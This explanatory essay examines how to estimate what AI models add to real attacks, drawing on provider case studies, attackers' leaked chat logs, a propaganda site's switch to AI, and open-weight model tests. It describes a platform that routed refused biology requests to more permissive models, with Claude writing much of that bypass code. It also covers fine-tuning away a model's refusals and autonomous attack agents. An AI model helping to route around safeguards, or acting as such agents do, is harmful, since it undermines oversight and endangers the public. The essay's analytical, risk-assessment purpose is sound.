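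According to Höfler, who draws on work by the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, courts count an exposure as a cause if the harm would otherwise have happened later or not at all. The usual calculation largely misses people who would have suffered the same harm later, so it can seriously underestimate the probability of causation. This is another objection to the doubling rule. Schachtman Law's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) replies that epidemiologists can calculate the risk ratio within specific periods after exposure.

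That reply is partly right, and the same approach would help with AI trials. People with models completed the cell culture task about six days sooner on average, but someone who finished on day 30 instead of day 36 counts as a success at eight weeks either way. Suppose 40% of people with models and 15% of those without had succeeded by day 30 (these figures are invented). The lower bound would then be 0.63 for success by day 30, compared with 0.20 for success by the end of the trial. Both bounds could be correct, and an inquiry would have to decide which date matters. If the victim was about to repair the weakness that the attacker used, a few days could have decided whether the attack succeeded.

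The size of the harm raises the same difficulty. Suppose a gang with AI agents broke into 40 companies and would have broken into five without them. The probability that the gang needed the agents is 0 if the harm is defined as "at least one break-in" and 1 if it is defined as "more than 20 break-ins". Here it makes more sense to estimate the additional harm, which is 35 break-ins. That requires evidence about what this gang could do without the agents, such as its earlier attacks and a record of which steps its members carried out themselves.

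## Estimating a model's effect from the records of real incidents

Providers log what users ask their models to do, attackers leave files on servers, and propaganda sites keep their old articles. Investigators can use these records to reconstruct what happened and estimate what the attacker would have managed without a model. Unlike a controlled trial, this method has no comparison group, so the estimate depends heavily on judgement.

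### Working backwards

Investigators first have to establish that the attacker used a model. A provider can tell from its logs whether the attacker used one of its own models, but outsiders have to look for traces. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), an analysis of texts from an influence campaign, relies on prompts that the operators published by accident and on repetition across the texts.

Investigators then list the tasks the model did and ask what the attacker would otherwise have needed for each one, such as an existing program, a hired specialist or more time, and whether this attacker could have got it. In one operation Anthropic describes, someone in China who spoke no Arabic used Claude to approach people in Syria in the local dialect. The obvious alternative is an Arabic speaker. A state agency probably employs some, so a model would mainly save those employees time, but a lone fraudster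 might not find one willing to help.

Sometimes the records allow a rough calculation. A Chinese company used Claude to pose as single people on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented people talked to at least 25,000 users, and Claude accounted for about 2.36 million messages. If a paid worker could send one message a minute for eight hours a day, the company would have needed about 350 people working every day of the fortnight:

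2,360,000 ÷ (60 × 8 × 14) ≈ 351

The company already paid people to make video calls and answer some of the messages, so it knew how to recruit them. Claude therefore probably saved it wages rather than making the fraud possible. But if the company had needed to pay 350 people, it might have run a much smaller fraud. To estimate the additional harm, we would need to know what each victim spent and how many workers the company could have afforded.

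### Speed, scale and depth

The last step is to compare the attack with the alternative. Anthropic does this by asking how AI changed an attack's speed, scale and depth. Speed is the easiest to observe, because logs record when an attacker got in and when they took the data. Scale can mean the number of victims or the amount of data. Anthropic doesn't define depth, but in its case studies the word seems to mean how far an attacker got into a victim's systems and how much they could do there.

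The company's definition of uplift covers both increased capability and additional harm, which can differ a good deal. One Russian-speaking criminal used AI agents to attack about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. The agents increased the attacker's capability by letting one operation attack many companies at once, but every attempt to reach the model failed, so the added capability did not lead to that particular harm.

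Speeding up an attack can also increase the number of victims if the attacker has limited time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thief breaks into a software provider and can copy its customers' data until the provider notices ten days later. Working by hand for ten hours a day, and spending two hours on each customer, he would reach 50. If AI agents reach 200 in the same period, they add 150 victims. If the provider would have noticed only after two months, he could have reached all 200 by hand, and the agents would have saved him time without adding victims.

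### The ShinyHunters thefts

The cases Anthropic links to ShinyHunters resemble this example. One suspected affiliate broke into a company that supplies software over the internet, then took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work, including the 34-hour extraction of login tokens described earlier.

The evidence for what the agents did is fairly strong, because Anthropic could see the work they did through Claude. It also contacted victims and government authorities, who could check some of what the thieves had taken. Other details come from the criminals, who claimed, for example, that they could control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Anthropic does not present this claim as confirmed.

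The group's earlier data thefts offer a baseline. Anthropic says that before criminals had AI, they already searched the internet for ways into companies, stole data and sold it, and that none of the cyber operations it describes depended on a technique entirely new to defenders. The group could therefore commit this kind of crime without a model, but it is unclear how much faster or larger the thefts became with one.

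Anthropic does not answer that with figures. The table shows what a comparison would need.

| Measure | With AI | Needed for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Full control of one victim's cloud environment in about three hours | How long the same people took in similar break-ins without AI |
| Scale | Data from about 200 customers of one provider | How many customers they reached through one provider before |
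| Depth | Agents found and extracted data in systems the operators often may not have understood | How far the operators got into unfamiliar systems by themselves |

Figures for the whole collective might not be enough. Anthropic says the affiliates used their own tools and methods, so an earlier theft by other members would be weak evidence of what the affiliates could do. The affiliates might also have become more skilled since their last attack, with or without AI.

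The figure of 200 customers depends partly on which company the thieves broke into. In another theft by a suspected affiliate, the attacker used Claude to understand the software and build tools for bulk copying, and took data from thousands of customer organisations. Anthropic describes Claude's role in that theft as assistance, yet it reached far more customers than the theft in which agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic warns that autonomy is not the same as harm, and says people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

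Anthropic also says the attackers processed data at volumes "no individual human operator could manage manually". That is probably true, but the attack should be compared with what the thieves could have done using ordinary programs, which can copy records in bulk. Someone would have had to write those programs and adapt them to each victim's systems, and the agents probably saved the most labour on that work. The evidence supports a substantial saving, but we can't estimate from it how many of the 200 customers would have avoided the theft without the agents.

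### The avian influenza researcher

In the second case, Anthropic judged that the model had contributed little. In May 2026, the company discovered that a researcher outside the United States had been using Claude to plan experiments on how highly dangerous bird flu viruses adapt to mammals. Such work can help scientists recognise a natural pandemic threat early, but it can also produce knowledge or viruses that make a pandemic more likely. Anthropic does not say that the researcher meant any harm.

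The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using it to design studies, analyse data, decide which experiments to do first and edit the results. The conversations were all with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's weakest class of models, because its safeguards blocked this kind of work on stronger ones. Anthropic concluded that the uplift was "primarily clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design".

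Anthropic had two main reasons for its low estimate. First, it had examined the conversations in detail and believed that the two models couldn't do biology at an expert's level. Second, the researcher worked in a credible institution, and labels on the data suggested that the group had access to virus samples. Someone in that position already has much of what a novice lacks, so the models would have had less to add.

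But "clerical" is an odd word for help with designing studies and choosing experiments. It may be fair if Claude only tidied up the researcher's own ideas, but if the researcher adopted an experiment Claude suggested, the help was scientific, even if a good colleague would have suggested the same thing. Anthropic's account leaves out which suggestions the researcher used. The number of messages is also hard to interpret, since someone might send thousands because the model is useful or because its answers keep needing correction.

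The company also says that a stronger model would have given substantially more uplift. This is plausible, but nobody observed the researcher using one. The project was at a very early stage, so it had no finished result that the model could have sped up. An outside virologist could test the company's judgement by reading a sample of the conversations, marking the suggestions that changed the plan, and estimating how long the researcher would have taken to do the same work with a search engine and ordinary statistical software.

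A model's effect also depends on the kind of task, as another of Anthropic's biology cases shows. A customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The draft took about an hour. A scientist would normally need much longer, so the model probably saved a lot of writing time. The laboratory work would still take as long, unless the better or earlier application brought in money that the scientist would not otherwise have had.

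### Judging one's own product

A provider that publishes these judgements has a stake in them. Anthropic might prefer to find a small effect, since a large one could expose it to lawsuits and suggest that its safeguards had failed. In the bird flu case, it cites the researcher's use of weak models as evidence that its safeguards work. It might also gain from finding a large effect, because that would make its models look powerful and support its argument for restricting advanced biology tools to approved users. We can't tell from these incentives which way a particular estimate is wrong, but they are a good reason to have someone else check it.

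Outsiders have confirmed parts of some cases. In July 2026, Microsoft published an account of methods that the Russian espionage group also used, and investigators of the Wagner mercenary group gave Anthropic the tip that led it to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. This evidence supports the claim that the operations happened. To check how much Claude contributed, an outsider would need the conversations, or at least a detailed list of the tasks and the time each took.

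A provider also sees only what happens on its own service. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched, so Anthropic's data probably understate what the most capable attackers do. This limit can also make a model look more important to an operation than it was. In the Central African case, the standing instructions and reused templates showed that the operators had done most of their planning before they wrote any prompts. An investigator who had only the prompts might have credited Claude with more of the operation.

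Comparing several providers' accounts helps in estimating how much one model contributed to an incident. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as Google's Gemini models. If two providers found that the same attacker had used both their models for the same task, neither could assume the attacker had depended on its model alone.

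The third objection is that the cases a provider publishes may not be representative. Anthropic says that its case studies are not typical and that it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found. A striking case can show that a certain kind of misuse is possible, but not how often models help attackers, and an average across such cases would exaggerate the effect. Broader searches give a better sense of how common misuse is. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

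Failed attempts are useful for the same reason. A French-speaking activist who used Claude to attack political parties and related organisations got into at least 14 of 42 targets, or about one in three. We couldn't calculate that rate from a list of victims alone. To measure uplift, we would also need the success rate of a similar activist without AI.

### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

Researchers can also get the prompts from a source other than the provider, which has a stake in the result. AI coding tools often store a record of each conversation on the user's computer. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, published an analysis of such records from attackers using Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The hackers had accidentally exposed the records online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

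The logs are particularly good evidence of an attacker's skill. A person who asks how to run a program, or can't say what is wrong with it, probably couldn't have written it. Talos used such clues and the attackers' other files to judge what they could do on their own. The table gives four of Talos's cases.

| Operator | Skill, as Talos judged it | What the logs show AI doing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
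| Owner of a network of hijacked Android TVs | Little understanding of programming | Writing basic software for flooding websites with traffic | Working software, but no attack described |
| Bulk email sender | Experienced with email, weaker as a programmer | Building and running the mailing system | Mail went out, but authentication kept failing |
| Cryptocurrency miner | Intermediate operator, weaker as a programmer | Administering servers, with no direct link to the mining tools | Up to 582 machines connected, and payments received |
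| Security tester who may have lacked permission | Junior to intermediate | Running more than 500 commands | About 1.9 million passwords tried in one attack, with no successful login |

The TV owner is the clearest case of a model supplying a skill that the attacker lacked. The model wrote the basic software before it objected to his requests, and he seemed to control nearly 2,000 televisions. Without the model, he could not easily have written the software, but he might have bought or copied something similar. The logs are good evidence of whether he could have written it himself, but they contain very little about whether he could have got it elsewhere.

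The model's mistakes make its effect on the email sender harder to estimate. Talos concluded that AI had significantly expanded what he could do, and he often left the technical work entirely to it. But in a substantial share of the conversations, the AI was trying to fix problems that its own earlier changes had caused, so counting all the hours it worked would overstate what he gained. A fair estimate would subtract the time spent on repairs and compare the rest with what he would have got from an existing mailing service, if one had accepted his business.

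The miner's case is the clearest example of the difference between the use of AI and its effect. He made money from other people's computers and used AI throughout his server operations, but the recovered conversations do not show him using it to create or deploy the mining tools. He got into many of the machines because their owners had not changed the default passwords. Talos thinks AI helped compensate for his weak programming, which may be true of his other work. This evidence does not support attributing his mining income to AI.

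A large amount of AI work can also produce nothing, as with the security tester's 1.9 million passwords, which ordinary password-guessing software could have tried too. Another operator had an AI assistant carry out more than 4,200 actions in two long sessions. The assistant found a way to watch recordings from private cameras but failed to take over the server. Counting actions would show that both attackers were busy but miss the difference in what they achieved.

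Talos concludes that existing skill largely determines what people can do with AI. Novices could make malicious tools but struggled to improve them, while experts built much more capable systems. One such system, Hephaestus, could run an entire attack without human action, and its operators broke into a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia. These results don't show that experts gained more from AI than novices did, because experts would also have done better without it. Measuring each group's gain would require comparing its results with and without AI, which the logs don't allow.

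The people in this sample exposed their own records, so they were probably more careless than the average attacker, and perhaps less skilled. Anthropic's case studies, by contrast, tend to cover unusually impressive operations. Together the two sources cover a wider range of attackers than either does alone, but both leave out those who were careful and undetected. More records are turning up. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security company SOCRadar found AI chats on seven exposed servers linked to affiliates of two ransomware groups.

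Occasionally, a record includes attacks by the same person with and without AI. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in an incident database, describes a hacker whose autonomous AI attacks failed because they could not get past login checks. The hacker's conventional manual attacks stole data. If that is right, the confirmed theft did not need the autonomous system. But the targets may have differed in difficulty, and the hacker might have turned to AI for the harder ones. The entry is also an AI-generated summary that contradicts itself, since it begins by saying that the AI-driven attacks enabled data theft.

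### Counting and scoring incidents

Individual cases don't show how common AI-assisted attacks are. To track these attacks, the security writer Daniel Miessler built a public register, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), which he introduced in November 2026. It covers attacks since 2023 in which, according to published reports, attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of using it (Miessler, 2026, *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*). By 17 November, it listed 289 attacks.

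It grades the evidence of AI use in each case. In 146 cases, AI use is "confirmed", meaning that the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states it and has evidence such as recovered prompts. In 110, the evidence is "strong", meaning that a credible security company or agency inferred AI use from traces such as the style of the code. The other 33 are "suspected". These grades concern only whether the attacker used AI, not how much difference the AI made.

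The register also records how much of the work AI did. It assisted a human in 197 attacks, worked semi-autonomously in 67 and ran by itself in 25. The last two groups have grown quickly:

| Year | Reported attacks | AI semi-autonomous or on its own | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

Attackers are almost certainly giving AI more of the work, since the providers' cases and the recovered logs show the same trend. The size of the increase is uncertain because the register counts published reports. Companies now look harder for AI in attacks, and journalists may be more likely to write about an attack that AI ran by itself. Only 57 of the 289 entries have reports from two or more independent publishers, so most depend on one organisation's account.

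An AI's degree of autonomy also doesn't show whether it was necessary. Knowing how much of the work AI did helps us identify what needs replacing in the counterfactual, but not how hard it would be to replace. The register includes frauds in which criminals imitated a company's managers on video calls. AI only "assisted" in these, but a convincing live imitation would have been very hard to produce without it. By contrast, an agent that breaks into a server by itself may be doing something that a standard attack program could have done.

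Anthropic has tried to score the model's contribution directly. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) give each of the 832 banned accounts mentioned at the start a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of three components: the threat the attacker poses, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second.

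Guru and colleagues take the rise as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily. They may be right, but the total score does not measure how much difference AI made. An experienced spy with important victims could score highly even if the model contributed little. The score for the model's contribution would be more informative if published separately, although it would also depend on a judgement about what the attacker could have done alone.

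The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also chose accounts with enough detail to classify the activity, which probably favours heavy Claude users. Their breakdown by task is more useful for a counterfactual estimate. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools, mostly malicious software, while only 6.5% used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. The smaller group may have gained more from the model, because attackers can often buy or copy tools, but decisions inside an unfamiliar network are harder to buy ready-made.

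### A propaganda site before and after AI

In a natural experiment, researchers estimate a cause's effect from a change they did not arrange. If an operation adopts a model on a known date and leaves a full record of its output, the operation's earlier work can serve as the baseline. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) found such a case in DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation.

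Until September 2023, the site mostly copied articles word for word from a few partisan outlets, sometimes replacing the original outlet's name with its own. From 20 September, it published rewritten versions instead. The facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere on the same day, but the wording was new. One of the first carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others contained leftover instructions, such as one to be cynical about the US government and NATO.

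Wack and colleagues collected almost every article the site had published and analysed the 22,889 from April to November 2023. This period ended before the BBC exposed the operation in December, so publicity could not have affected the results. After adopting AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day.

Output had fallen sharply in the two months before the change, so comparing the AI period with those months would have exaggerated the increase. The researchers therefore used the busier months before the drop to calculate the figure of 2.4. They also found a significant increase using a regression discontinuity, which fits a trend on each side of a date and estimates the jump between them.

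The dip is still unexplained. The operators may have slowed down while they built the new system, in which case the dip was an effect of adopting AI. Or they may have been short of staff or money and then received more of both in September. The researchers say they can't rule out other internal changes made at the same time. The site also switched to new sources, mainly Fox News and Russian state media, which may have given it more material. On 7 October, less than three weeks after the change, Hamas attacked Israel, which gave every news site more to report.

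A comparison site would help separate these effects. Suppose a similar propaganda site that did not adopt AI had increased its output by half over the same months. Dividing 2.4 by 1.5 gives 1.6, which would be a better estimate of the AI's effect on DC Weekly, provided that the two sites would otherwise have grown at the same rate. The 1.5 is invented, but it illustrates how a busy news season could account for part of an apparent effect.

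The old method also makes the result harder to interpret. Copying an article takes very little work, and a simple program can do it thousands of times, so if DC Weekly's output was limited before September, writing was probably not the main obstacle. The leaked text shows that the operators also used AI to score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to publish. AI may have increased output by speeding up this selection, or the operators may have automated the whole site when they added the model, in which case ordinary software might have achieved much of the increase.

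AI could have made more difference to what the site was able to publish. It translated Russian articles into English and gave mainstream reports a partisan slant, which copying could not do. Wack and colleagues also report that the range of topics widened, using a measure called entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an article that a statistical model assigns to topic i. The researchers calculated H for each article and averaged the results, which measures how many topics a typical article mixes together. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, though they call it almost double. A site whose articles each dealt with a single topic would score zero even if it covered every topic in the news. The wider choice of sources is therefore better evidence of breadth than the entropy figure.

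To test whether quality had suffered, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, chosen at random from ten published before the change and ten published after it. Reading an article from either period made people more likely to agree with its main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the website about equally credible either way. The older articles were copied from other outlets, so the study compared the AI versions with text from established publications, not with what the operators could have written themselves.

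None of this measures how many people the site misled, and more articles need not mean more influence. Anthropic describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of the articles drew little visible response. DC Weekly's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. According to Wack and colleagues, the operation crafted such stories carefully, and its copied or rewritten news probably served mainly to make the site look genuine.

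AI's contribution to the harm would then depend on whether people would have trusted the yacht story less on a site with fewer than half as many articles. We can't tell from the survey, because respondents judged the site after reading an article, not after browsing a busy or sparse front page. Researchers could test this by showing people the same false story on two versions of the site, one with the volume of news it carried before AI and one with the volume afterwards.

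## How open-weight and API access change the comparison

Anthropic could describe its cases in such detail because the attackers used Claude through an API, which let the company examine their activity and close their accounts. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider could have watched or stopped them. How a developer releases a model therefore affects what it can do about an attack and how much anyone can find out afterwards.

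### The model and the developer's decision

An investigator can ask what would have happened if the model had not existed, or if its developer had acted differently. The two answers can be very different. In the earlier example of an intruder who got working code from two models, the attack might have been impossible without any model, but it would have made no difference if only one provider had refused.

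With API access, the developer makes many decisions about the same attacker. It could have refused a request, noticed a pattern over several weeks or banned the account, and each of these has its own counterfactual. For example, a ban on the third day of a ten-day theft can prevent only what the thief would have taken in the last seven days.

With an open-weight model, the developer's main decision is whether to release it, and that decision applies to everyone at once. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), developers who release a model this way permanently lose the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. They could instead have released it later, removed dangerous training material first, or given it only to approved users. But if one developer holds a model back, another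 will probably publish an equally good one some months later. Withholding the model might therefore have prevented an attack in the first month after release, but probably not one two years later.

### What a refusal prevents

For a single attacker, the effect of a refusal is

difference made by a refusal = harm with the model − harm with the attacker's best substitute

The best substitute is the available alternative that would serve the attacker best, which may even be a new account with the same company. If the attacker would give up rather than switch, the second term is zero.

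An extortion gang, for example, might use a closed model (one available only through its provider) to break into 20 companies a month. If each break-in costs the victim $100,000, the monthly loss is $2 million. The table shows what a refusal would prevent, depending on what the gang would use instead. All the figures are invented.

| Best substitute | Break-ins in the first month | Loss | Difference made by a refusal |
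|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hacking tools | 5 | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| A weak open-weight model | 8 | $0.8 million | $1.2 million |
| A strong open-weight model | 16 | $1.6 million | $0.4 million |
| The same strong model, after a week of setting it up | 12 | $1.2 million | $0.8 million |

When someone publishes the strong open-weight model, the harm that a refusal prevents falls from $1.2 million to $0.4 million, although the closed model is as dangerous as before. The $0.8 million drop is the extra harm that the gang can now do after a refusal. The gang needs a week to set up the new model, which halves that extra harm in the first month but not afterward.

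The top row also shows what the monthly loss would be if there were no language models. Models in general add $1.5 million to that loss, but once the strong open-weight model has been released, the closed model's provider can prevent only $0.4 million by refusing.

Some attackers can't switch so easily. If half of these gangs could run the strong model and the other half had to use ordinary tools, the average loss after a refusal would be $1.05 million. A refusal would then prevent an average of $0.95 million in losses per gang, more than twice as much as for the gangs that can switch. An estimate based only on the most capable attackers would miss most of that benefit.

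### Users who switched

One of Anthropic's biology cases shows substitution. In May 2026, an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic does not say that they intended harm.

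The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to language models in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developers knew their customers disliked refusals, so they built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, but the operator regained access within days. The developers then changed the service to send biology requests to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if a prohibited request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developers had described as a fix for excessive refusals.

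Investigators usually have to guess what an attacker would have done after a refusal. In this case, the platform's own software shows it. But Anthropic doesn't report what the other models answered or how their answers compared with what Claude could have given, so we know the scientists had a substitute but don't know how useful it was. The research also continued with some help from Claude, which edited later documents about it.

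The trouble the operator took to get back to Claude suggests that the other models did not meet all of the customers' needs equally well.

A banned user who returns under a new name can use the same model again, so the ban prevents only what they would have done while locked out. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes networks that resell access to its models and replace each banned account with a new one. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

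A ban can also come too late. In Mali, a Claude user built a surveillance system for the state intelligence service that covered about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models on site. Anthropic says its ban disrupted the software and design work but not the deployed system. Anthropic would have had to act while the user was still building the system to prevent it, and even then the user might have switched to another coding model.

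The use of several models in one operation does not alone show that one could replace another. The dating-app company described earlier used Claude for conversations and other companies' models for pictures and for the replies it suggested to its paid workers. Those models did different jobs from Claude's, and the case does not show whether any of them could have replaced it.

### What switching costs an attacker

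Attackers who switch models may lose time or get worse help. The bird flu researcher, for example, was limited to Anthropic's weakest models, but may have taken harder questions to another company's model at the same time.

Tests measure the loss in quality more directly. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the most capable closed models of the time. In one test, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. In the other, they had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

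| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited far enough to run any code the attacker chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers therefore compared what an attacker could get from a closed model that never refused with what the same attacker could get from an open-weight substitute. These are the two terms in the formula, measured in test results instead of harm.

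An attacker would have lost a great deal on the browser flaws by switching. The loss on the network attack depends on whether the attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But repeated attempts on a real network would probably set off alarms, and the simulated network had no active defenders.

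The largest open-weight models are also hard to run privately. Kimi K3's parameters take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the research organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI argue that this concentrates misuse of the largest models among attackers with plenty of resources. They add that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result. Other attackers then don't have to modify the model themselves, but they still need somewhere to run it.

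Price is less of an obstacle with open-weight models. AISI calculated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. An attacker who is short of money might choose a weaker, cheaper model even if no model had refused to help.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

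As open-weight models improve, a closed provider can prevent less by refusing. One way to track this is to measure how long open-weight models take to match a closed model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index of general ability. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted back from the day its parameters became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well.

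Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on the index in early December 2026, was 64 days behind when its parameters came out on 4 November, as Claude Fable 5.1 had already reached its score. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind when it was released on 1 December. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the typical lag at about four months on another general index and 4.4 months measured by the length of task a model can complete.

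In July 2026, AISI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on short tasks and one nearly seven months older on simulated network attacks. The longer figure is less certain because AISI had fewer of these simulations, but it may be more relevant to a real break-in, which takes many steps, as the simulations do.

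The lag is roughly how long a closed provider can withhold a capability before attackers can get it from an open-weight model. On Raschka's index, open-weight models reached the level of Claude Fable 5.1 after about two months. But a general index can be misleading about a particular kind of attack. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on that index at release, yet it could not fully exploit any of the 41 browser flaws.

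Even a delay of a few months can prevent harm. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, since they can use the best closed models before attackers have an unrestricted equivalent. For example, if a company repairs a flaw in the third month, a refusal that delays an attack on that flaw until the fourth month has prevented the attack.

### Testing a model before publishing it

A developer about to publish a model's parameters has to estimate the difference in advance. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) asks whether attackers could fine-tune (further train) the larger model to reach the company's "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, which is a question about absolute capability. It also addresses marginal risk by asking whether releasing the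 model would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers simulated an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained gpt-oss until it refused almost nothing, then trained one version on biology with a web browser and another on hacking puzzles. They compared the results with three other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its High capability level.

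On long written questions about biological threats, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it did better than human experts, who scored about 20%. Testing only the release version would have measured its refusals, which a competent attacker could remove.

The fine-tuned model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own four biology tests, by a single point. It generally did better than the other open-weight models, but it had a clear lead on only one test. On another it was about level with Kimi K2, on a third it was slightly ahead of DeepSeek, and on the remaining test the differences were within the margin of error. Fine-tuning brought little or no improvement in hacking, where o3 did better.

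Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open-weight models without significantly advancing them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models they compared it with, and they did not give those models the same tools. They therefore underestimated what attackers could already get from the other models and overstated how much gpt-oss added. But they used small training sets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did. These two errors work in opposite directions, and we can't tell which is larger. The researchers also warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each adds only a little, so developers should consider absolute risk too.

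### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot went further and tried to reduce the difference its new model would make. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says the company did not want to publish a model that would push cyber capability past its current limit. It removed hacking-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training texts and from the practice environments in which the model learned by trial and error. The released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's test on real software flaws, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

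| Compared with | Its score | Difference for Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without the cuts | 90.5% | 9.5 points lower |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% | 4.7 points lower |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% | 47.7 points higher |

The first row shows that Moonshot's decision to remove the data had a modest effect. The released model still solved about nine-tenths as many tasks as the version without the cuts. The second row shows that, on this test, the release added nothing for an attacker who could already use DeepSeek's model. Without the cuts, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been 4.8 points ahead of DeepSeek's model instead of behind it. However, an attacker who had only Kimi K3 gained a much better hacking tool despite the cuts.

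These scores are for the model as Moonshot released it. To estimate what attackers could get from it, someone would need to train it on hacking material and test it again, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If a short training run brought the score back to 90%, the cuts would have delayed attackers only briefly.

Evidence on the value of removing training data is mixed. Concordia AI and Z.AI call it one of the most durable defences, because fine-tuning can't reactivate a skill that a model never learned. But OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as a comparable model trained without that reduction. Halving the data still leaves the model plenty to learn from, so a more thorough removal might have worked better.

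### When no provider has logs

When an attacker has used a model through an API, investigators can ask the provider what the attacker requested, what the model answered and when. If the attacker ran an open-weight model privately, no provider has that record. Investigators may not be able to tell which model the attacker used, or whether they used one. They also lack the failed requests and bad answers they would need to judge whether the model saved or wasted the attacker's time.

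This makes the model's effect harder to establish, even if it was just as large, because investigators have to multiply the probability of necessity by the probability that the attacker used a model at all. It also makes a low count of incidents involving open-weight models weak evidence that they cause little harm.

API access doesn't guarantee logs. The platform in the chikungunya case hid its users' requests by reaching Claude through a service that kept no record of them. Logs can exist for open-weight models, since a developer may also host the model itself. Moonshot, for example, also offers Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API, where it can see what users do. Some attackers' computers contain chat records too, as Cisco Talos found, but investigators have to get hold of the computer first.

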